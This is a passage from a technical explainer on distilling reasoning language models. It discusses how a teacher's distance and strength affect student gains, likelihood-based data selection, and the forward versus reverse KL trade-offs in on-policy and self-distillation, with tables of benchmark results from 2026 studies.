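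Strong teachers often produced mediocre students. Qwen-3-235B-Thinking scored 91.2 on four mathematics tests, but Qwen-2.5-7B reached only 45.0 after training on its solutions. The same student reached 51.8 after training on solutions from Qwen-3-4B-Thinking, a model about one-sixtieth the size of the first teacher. On average, the rank correlation between a student's score and its teacher's own score was 0.23, and the correlation with the teacher's size was 0.01.

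Likelihood did not determine which teacher was best either, as the results with three of Qwen-2.5-7B's teachers have already shown. The table below gives the model's results with six of its teachers, ordered by the surprisal of their solutions under the model. The last column is a ratio that combines surprisal with token rank, and lower values are meant to indicate better training text.

| Teacher | Average surprisal | Teacher's score | Student's score | Rank-surprisal ratio |
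|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magistral-Small | 0.55 | 71.0 | 47.6 | 3.09 |
| Nemotron-Super | 0.60 | 82.3 | 48.3 | 3.08 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.65 | 82.5 | 52.0 | 2.89 |
| Qwen-3-30B-Thinking | 0.77 | 92.3 | 50.0 | 2.95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.83 | 91.1 | 47.8 | 3.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.36 | 83.4 | 42.7 | 3.83 |

The best results again come from teachers that differ moderately from the student. But the two best teachers in the table are Qwen models, like the student, and the worst comes from another family. Four of the five students were Qwen models, so much of the pattern could be due to whether the teacher and student belong to the same family.

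The fifth student, Llama-3.1-8B, also learned most from a Qwen teacher, the 4-billion-parameter one, with DeepSeek-R1 a tenth of a point behind. This suggests that Qwen's solutions suit non-Qwen students too, though one Llama model is weak evidence.

### Combining rank with surprisal

As the earlier comparison of "408" with "distributive" showed, a token can be very unlikely and still rank high. Yang and colleagues therefore divide rank by surprisal:

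$$\mathrm{RSR} = \frac{\sum_k \min(\mathrm{rank}_k,\, 100)}{\sum_k \mathrm{surprisal}_k}$$

The sums run over the tokens of a solution. A low rank-surprisal ratio means that the text is unexpected but made of tokens that the student ranks highly. The cap of 100 stops a few very strange tokens from dominating the total.

In the multiplication example, the first three tokens of "The answer is 408" each rank first and "408" ranks third, so the ranks add up to 6. Suppose the eight ranks for the textbook answer add up to 60.

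| Answer | Sum of ranks | Total surprisal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual answer: "The answer is 418." | 4 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Corrected answer: "The answer is 408." | 6 | 7.2 | 0.8 |
| Worked answer | 13 | 2.4 | 5.5 |
| Textbook answer | 60 | 19.7 | 3.0 |

The ratio ranks the corrected answer first, because that answer is unlikely under the model at just one point and even there departs only mildly from what the model would favor. The ratio has two weaknesses. It does not measure correctness, so a wrong number with the same probability as 408 would get the same ratio. It also ranks the worked answer last because its tokens are very predictable, although the answer is correct and a model could improve a lot by giving it more often. This second weakness matters less for the long solutions Yang and colleagues designed the measure for, since all of them contain many predictable tokens.

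For each student, they compared the ratio with test scores across the 11 teachers. The rank correlation averaged 0.86, compared with 0.49 for surprisal alone and 0.59 for rank alone. It fell to 0.82 when they raised the cap from 100 to 500, and to 0.70 when they lowered it to 50 or removed it. Because the correlation is this sensitive to the cap, the formula may fit these teachers better than it would fit new ones.

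### Selecting answers by likelihood

If closeness to the student's own writing were enough, developers could simply train on the most likely answers. Existing methods do this. GRAPE, for example, scores candidate answers by their likelihood under the student. Yang and colleagues tested the idea by choosing one solution per problem from a pool of 33, three from each teacher. These are the students' average scores after training on 5,000 solutions chosen in different ways:

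| Student | Random choice | Lowest surprisal | Highest quality, by a model judge | Lowest rank-surprisal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1 | 23.5 | 25.6 | 28.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 27.9 | 28.9 | 32.8 | 34.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 45.7 | 46.4 | 51.8 | 53.2 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 53.9 | 53.3 | 59.1 | 61.4 |
| Qwen-3-14B | 70.2 | 73.4 | 73.4 | 78.6 |

Choosing the likeliest solution beat a random choice by about one point on average, while choosing by the ratio beat it by more than seven. The mixture selected by the ratio was also better than any single teacher's solutions for four of the five students. These results are stronger evidence than the correlation, although they come from the same teachers, students and problems.

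A rule derived from optimization also favours the middle. *LARK* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) estimates how quickly a student's loss would fall on each candidate solution. This rate is the squared size of the gradient divided by the loss, and the method approximates it from the student's output probabilities without computing gradients. For a single token with probability $p$, and many rivals that are each unlikely, the approximation is roughly $(1-p)^2 / (-\log p)$, which is 0.09 when $p$ is 0.9, 0.41 when it is 0.3 and 0.16 when it is 0.002. A very likely token leaves little to learn, and a very unlikely one has a large loss compared with its gradient. The paper reports better results than earlier selection methods across several students and tasks. However, a quickly falling loss shows only that the student is learning the text, not whether the text is worth learning.

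Likelihood works better as a criterion when every candidate already contains something new to the student. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) keeps the correct opening of a student's failed solution, collects several ways to continue it, and picks the continuation whose first eight sentences are most likely under the student. All the candidates depart from the student's mistake, so the most likely one is the easiest correction rather than a repetition of what the student would have written.

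### How on-policy distillation works

A student that trains only on a teacher's text gets no practice at continuing from its own mistakes. If it errs with probability $\varepsilon$ at each of $T$ steps, and one error can spoil every later step, the expected number of spoiled steps can grow in proportion to $\varepsilon T^2$. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, trace the remedy to DAgger, a 2011 method in which a learner acts and an expert then labels the situations the learner reached. On-policy distillation, which the earlier experiments on forgetting also used, applies this idea to language models. The student writes an answer, the teacher computes its own next-token probabilities at every position in that answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The updated student then writes new answers, and the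 process repeats.

The usual objective is a sum of KL divergences, one for each token the student wrote:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

This is the reverse KL divergence, where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and the average is over the student's probabilities. Suppose that after "The answer is", the student gives 418 a probability of 0.5, 398 a probability of 0.498 and 408 a probability of 0.002, while the teacher gives them 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98. The divergence at that position is 3.9.

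A version that needs less compute uses only the token the student chose and gives it a reward of $\log(\pi_T/\pi_\theta)$. The reward is −3.9 if the student writes 418 and +6.2 if it writes 408, which it does once in 500 tries. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found that this worked about as well as comparing the 64 most likely tokens at each position. They also note that the developers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 all use on-policy distillation.

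Self-distillation works the same way, except that the teacher is a copy of the student with extra information in its prompt, such as a worked solution. The student will not have that information after training, so it has to learn to answer without it.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes all the answers, so the data is always on-policy. The teacher's probabilities, which are the training target, can still be close to the student's or far from them, and results from 2026 experiments conflict on how much this matters.

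### Distance and strength

Li and colleagues argue that a good teacher must have a way of reasoning that is compatible with the student's, and must have learned something that the student's training has not covered.

To test compatibility, the researchers compared two four-billion-parameter teachers with broadly similar test scores. The student was Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which had not been through post-training. One teacher was the standard Qwen3-4B, in the mode that answers without long reasoning. The other started as a base model, like the student, and the researchers then trained it with reinforcement learning. The student learned more from this second teacher, whose most likely next tokens initially overlapped more with the student's. The two teachers' overlaps with the student later became similar, but the difference in student accuracy remained.

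Their evidence for the second condition includes a reversed experiment, in which a model was taught by its own earlier version. JustRL-1.5B was made by applying reinforcement learning to R1-Distill-1.5B, a small reasoning model. When the researchers used R1-Distill-1.5B as the teacher, JustRL lost everything it had gained from reinforcement learning. It fell to about the same level when the teacher was R1-Distill-7B, a larger model from the same family, even though that model scores slightly higher than JustRL. The larger teacher evidently assigned much the same probabilities to JustRL's text as the small one did.

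In *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured both the teacher's distance from the student and its strength in the same experiments. In the table, the lead is how many points higher the teacher scored than the student before training, calculated from the student's gain and the share of the gap it closed. KL is the per-token average at the first training step.

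| Student | Teacher | Teacher's lead | Starting KL | Student's gain | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | JustRL-1.5B | 17 | 0.455 | 12.0 | 71% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Skywork-7B | 31 | 0.210 | 6.3 | 20% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B | 18 | 0.136 | 2.8 | 16% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B after RL | 48 | 0.263 | 22.8 | 48% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | 14 | 0.099 | 2.1 | 14% |
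| Qwen3-4B (coding) | Itself after RL | 10 | 0.120 | 7.7 | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B (coding) | Qwen3-14B | 6 | 0.136 | 0.8 | 13% |

A small KL between teacher and student can mean that the teacher has little to teach. JustRL-1.5B and R1-Distill-7B outperformed the student, R1-Distill-1.5B, by almost the same amount. JustRL started more than three times as far from the student in KL, yet the student gained four times as much from it as from R1-Distill-7B. In both mathematics groups, the student gained more from teachers that started further away.

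The teacher's strength alone does not explain the results either. Skywork-7B, made by training R1-Distill-7B with reinforcement learning, led the student by nearly twice as much as JustRL did but improved it only about half as much. Students came closest to matching teachers that had been made by training those same students further. Such a teacher has the same architecture and nearly the same weights, so the student can in principle become identical to it. Zhao and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the loss keeps falling when the teacher's weights are close enough to the student's. With the larger teachers, the loss stopped falling early, while much of the difference between teacher and student remained. Zhao and colleagues have not established why.

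These results fit the findings from the 11 teachers on written solutions. A student learns most from teacher choices that it already rates as plausible but seldom makes. In the successful run with JustRL, the tokens that were among both models' 16 most likely held 97% to 99% of the probability, and training on those shared tokens alone worked as well as training on the student's full list of 16. Training mostly shifted probability between options the student already had. A single KL figure cannot show this, because it combines differences in skill, habit and format.

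The two studies disagree about whether fine-tuning the student on an incompatible teacher's answers before on-policy distillation helps. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the student on 200,000 answers, and distillation then worked much better. Zhao and colleagues did the same with two pairs of models and found no benefit. The final scores were 40.2 and 22.6 with the fine-tuning, compared with 42.7 and 22.7 without it. One possible reason is that Li and colleagues started from a base model, while both students in the other study had already been post-trained and may have differed less in style from their teachers.

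### Whether the teacher's scores track correctness

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, propose a different test of a teacher. They average $\log(\pi_T/\pi_\theta)$ over the tokens of each attempt by the student, then subtract the average for wrong attempts from the average for right ones. If the difference is positive, the teacher's scores favour right attempts, and if it is negative, training will on average encourage wrong attempts more than right ones.

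Researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with four teachers. The strongest, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, had a persistently negative result on this test. The best teacher was a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained the same way, whose result started negative but became positive as the student improved.

The difference in outcomes was modest, however. After plain on-policy distillation, the student averaged 28.1 on seven mathematics tests with the smaller teacher and 26.7 with the larger one. Clipping extreme token rewards at a threshold changed these averages to 28.6 and 28.1, and compressing the rewards on a logarithmic scale changed them to 30.4 and 26.8. The larger teacher's results were disappointing given that it averaged 65.4 itself, compared with 50.2 for the smaller one, but its student still scored far above the untrained base model, which averaged 4.5.

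With a better-prepared student, the order reversed. These are averages over four competition tests for the post-trained Qwen3-1.7B, with the cut-off on rewards:

| Teacher | Teacher's average | Student's average |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B after GRPO | 33.4 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-4B after GRPO | 54.0 | 34.4 |

The student fully caught up with the teacher derived from it. Training with the stronger teacher raised the student's score by one more point, still 20 points below that teacher's. A student can therefore learn nearly everything a similar teacher has to offer, and do so quickly, but its improvement is limited by how little that teacher has to add. A more distant teacher has more to offer, though the student may fail to learn most of it.

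Li and colleagues found that a teacher's scores can track correctness even when distillation fails. For the student R1-Distill-1.5B, they paired right attempts with wrong ones and measured how often each teacher gave the right one a higher average score. The rate was 75% for R1-Distill-7B, which taught the student nothing in their experiment, and 73% for JustRL-1.5B, which taught it well. They suspect that the larger teacher's feedback on individual tokens partly cancels out when training adds it up, but they did not test this. There is good reason to reject a teacher that scores wrong attempts higher, but this evidence suggests that scoring right ones higher is not enough reason to choose one.

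Researchers also disagree about whether distillation gives students new abilities. Wang and colleagues let each model try problems up to 1,024 times and found that the untrained student eventually solved about as many as the distilled ones. This suggests that distillation helps a student find answers in fewer attempts but doesn't help it solve problems it couldn't solve before. Qwen3's developers had earlier reported the opposite for their own models, in which distillation raised the share of problems solved within 64 attempts.

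### New skills and new facts

Which side of the dispute is right may depend on what the teacher has learned. Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, used an artificial task to separate skills from facts. The facts were 25 tables of random digits, such as one in which 4 and 7 give 1. Because the digits were random, a model couldn't use one entry to guess another. The skill was combining lookups in a branching calculation, where the model has to keep one result while it computes a second.

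Each student began with 20 lookup tables and could chain lookups in a straight line. A "fact teacher", trained from the same starting point, had learned five other tables, while a "skill teacher" had learned branching calculations with the original 20. Across four models, the skill teacher's students solved 79.1% of calculations whose branching patterns neither they nor their teacher had trained on, compared with 0.7% for a control group whose teacher had learned nothing extra. The fact teacher's students correctly answered only 13.1% of single lookups in the new tables.

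The likely cause is reverse KL. With it, the push on a token's raw score is in proportion to the probability the student already gives that token. Cho, Jeon and Choo (2026), in *Adaptive-Policy Distillation*, write the gradient with respect to the raw score $z_a$ of token $a$ as

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T)}{\partial z_a} = \pi_\theta(a)\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(a)}{\pi_T(a)} - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T)\right]$$

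In the earlier example, where the teacher gives 408 a probability of 0.98 and the student gives it 0.002, this produces an upward push of 0.02. Forward KL averages over the teacher's probabilities instead, and its push is the difference between the two probabilities, 0.978, which is almost 50 times as strong. A new fact depends on tokens to which the student gives very low probability, whereas a new skill mostly reorders steps that the student can already write.

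When Tang and Yang switched to forward KL, accuracy on the new tables rose from 11% to 54% for Qwen3-4B and from 33% to 94% for Gemma-2-2B. It made almost no difference whether the student or the teacher had written the text. For the branching skill, training on the student's own text made correct solutions more likely in every comparison.

A test with real questions gave a similar result, though the evidence is weaker. One teacher answered 85% of 809 questions about events of 2026 correctly, but after training its student answered 10% correctly, slightly below its starting score. A mathematics teacher raised its student's score from 17.4% to 23.9%, or 13 more problems out of 201.

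Cho and colleagues reached the same conclusion using a copy of the student, with a document in its prompt, as the teacher. They tested how well Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could answer questions about research papers without the papers in its prompt. On a scale from 0 to 1 for overlap with the correct answer, on-policy distillation scored 0.39, ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers scored 0.49, and a mixed method scored 0.56. Where the two models disagreed strongly, the mixed method shifted the loss towards forward KL and let the teacher influence which token came next.

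That second change deals with a problem that forward KL cannot solve. If the fact is the code ABCD and the student starts with X, the student never trains on the teacher's predictions for what follows A, AB or ABC, so it has to learn the code from front to back. In tests with random codes, forward KL on the student's own text failed on codes longer than a few dozen tokens, while forward KL on the teacher's text still worked.

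Results differ on whether on-policy distillation is bad at teaching facts. In the continual learning experiment by Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, self-distillation taught a model about recent disasters better than fine-tuning did. The reason for the difference is unclear.

### Continuing from the student's mistakes

A teacher can also start close to a student and become less useful as the student's answer goes on. Li and colleagues cut long attempts at different points and let the teacher finish them. The teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's after 1,000 tokens of the student's text, but only 2 points higher after 16,000. *Less is More* (2026) explains the decline as a shift from correcting the student's text to continuing it. The further the text strays from what the teacher would write, the more the teacher's probabilities reflect how such a text usually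 goes on. In line with this, Li and colleagues got the best results by limiting answers to between 3,000 and 7,000 tokens. Longer limits made training unstable, starting at the ends of the answers.

Even in self-distillation, where the teacher and student start out identical, the teacher can be much less likely to predict the correct solution when it continues from the student's attempts. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Adaptive Supervised Anchoring for On-Policy Self-Distillation*. Their teacher was a frozen copy of the student with the correct solution in its prompt, and the task was decimal arithmetic in a fixed format. When Qwen3-1.7B continued from the correct solution so far, its most likely next token matched the solution 78.0% of the time. When it continued from the student's attempts, the match rate was 3.0%. For Qwen3-4B, the rate fell from 80.4% to 6.5%.

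These figures probably exaggerate the loss, because the measure compares the teacher's token with the token at the same position in the reference solution. If the student has added a single word, even a teacher that continues perfectly will score badly because its tokens no longer line up with the reference. Also, after a mistake, the most helpful next token may be one that starts a correction, which the reference does not contain.

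Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, measured this more directly. They cut off Qwen3-1.7B's attempts partway and checked whether the model could still reach the right answer. On attempts that had originally failed, it succeeded 77% of the time with the solution in its prompt and 37% without. On attempts that had originally succeeded, it did so 99% of the time with the solution and 95% without. So the teacher can still be very useful after a mistake, at least on ordinary mathematics.

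However, much of that usefulness depends on the teacher having seen the solution. Suppose the student cannot tell two problems apart at some point, but the teacher has seen both solutions and puts all its probability on "add" in one and on "multiply" in the other. With forward KL, the best the student can do is give each word a probability of one half, and its loss stays at 0.69 however long it trains. Hossain and colleagues prove that, in general, the best student reproduces the average of the teacher's predictions over all the solutions the teacher might have seen.

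They therefore trained only on attempts that reached the right answer, where the teacher's advantage is small. This raised average scores by 3.2 to 3.8 points for Qwen3 models of three sizes. Standard self-distillation raised them by 3.05 points for the model with 1.7 billion weights, 1.98 for the one with 4 billion and only 0.14 for the one with 8 billion. The new method needs more sampling because it draws eight attempts per problem to find a correct one, and problems on which all eight fail provide no training data.

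Yang, Ding and colleagues kept the failed attempts and added a second loss, ordinary fine-tuning on the reference solution. This loss has a large weight when the student's attempt differs greatly from the reference, and the weight shrinks as the two become more similar. On the arithmetic task, the combination raised Qwen3-4B from 3.8% to 62.4%, compared with 56.4% for fine-tuning alone and 23.2% for self-distillation alone. It also caused much less forgetting than fine-tuning alone. The student's own attempts were so far from the required format that the teacher could give little useful feedback on them, so the student also needed to learn from text it hadn't written.

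The hint can also be less revealing. In *E²-OPSD*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) show the teacher a solved problem similar to the current one instead of the current problem's solution. The teacher sees an example of a method but still has to work out the answer, so its predictions depend less on information the student cannot see. The method scored up to 4.3 points higher on mathematics than standard self-distillation. However, it also switches between forward and reverse KL at each token, depending on which model is more uncertain, so the gain cannot be attributed to the new kind of hint alone.
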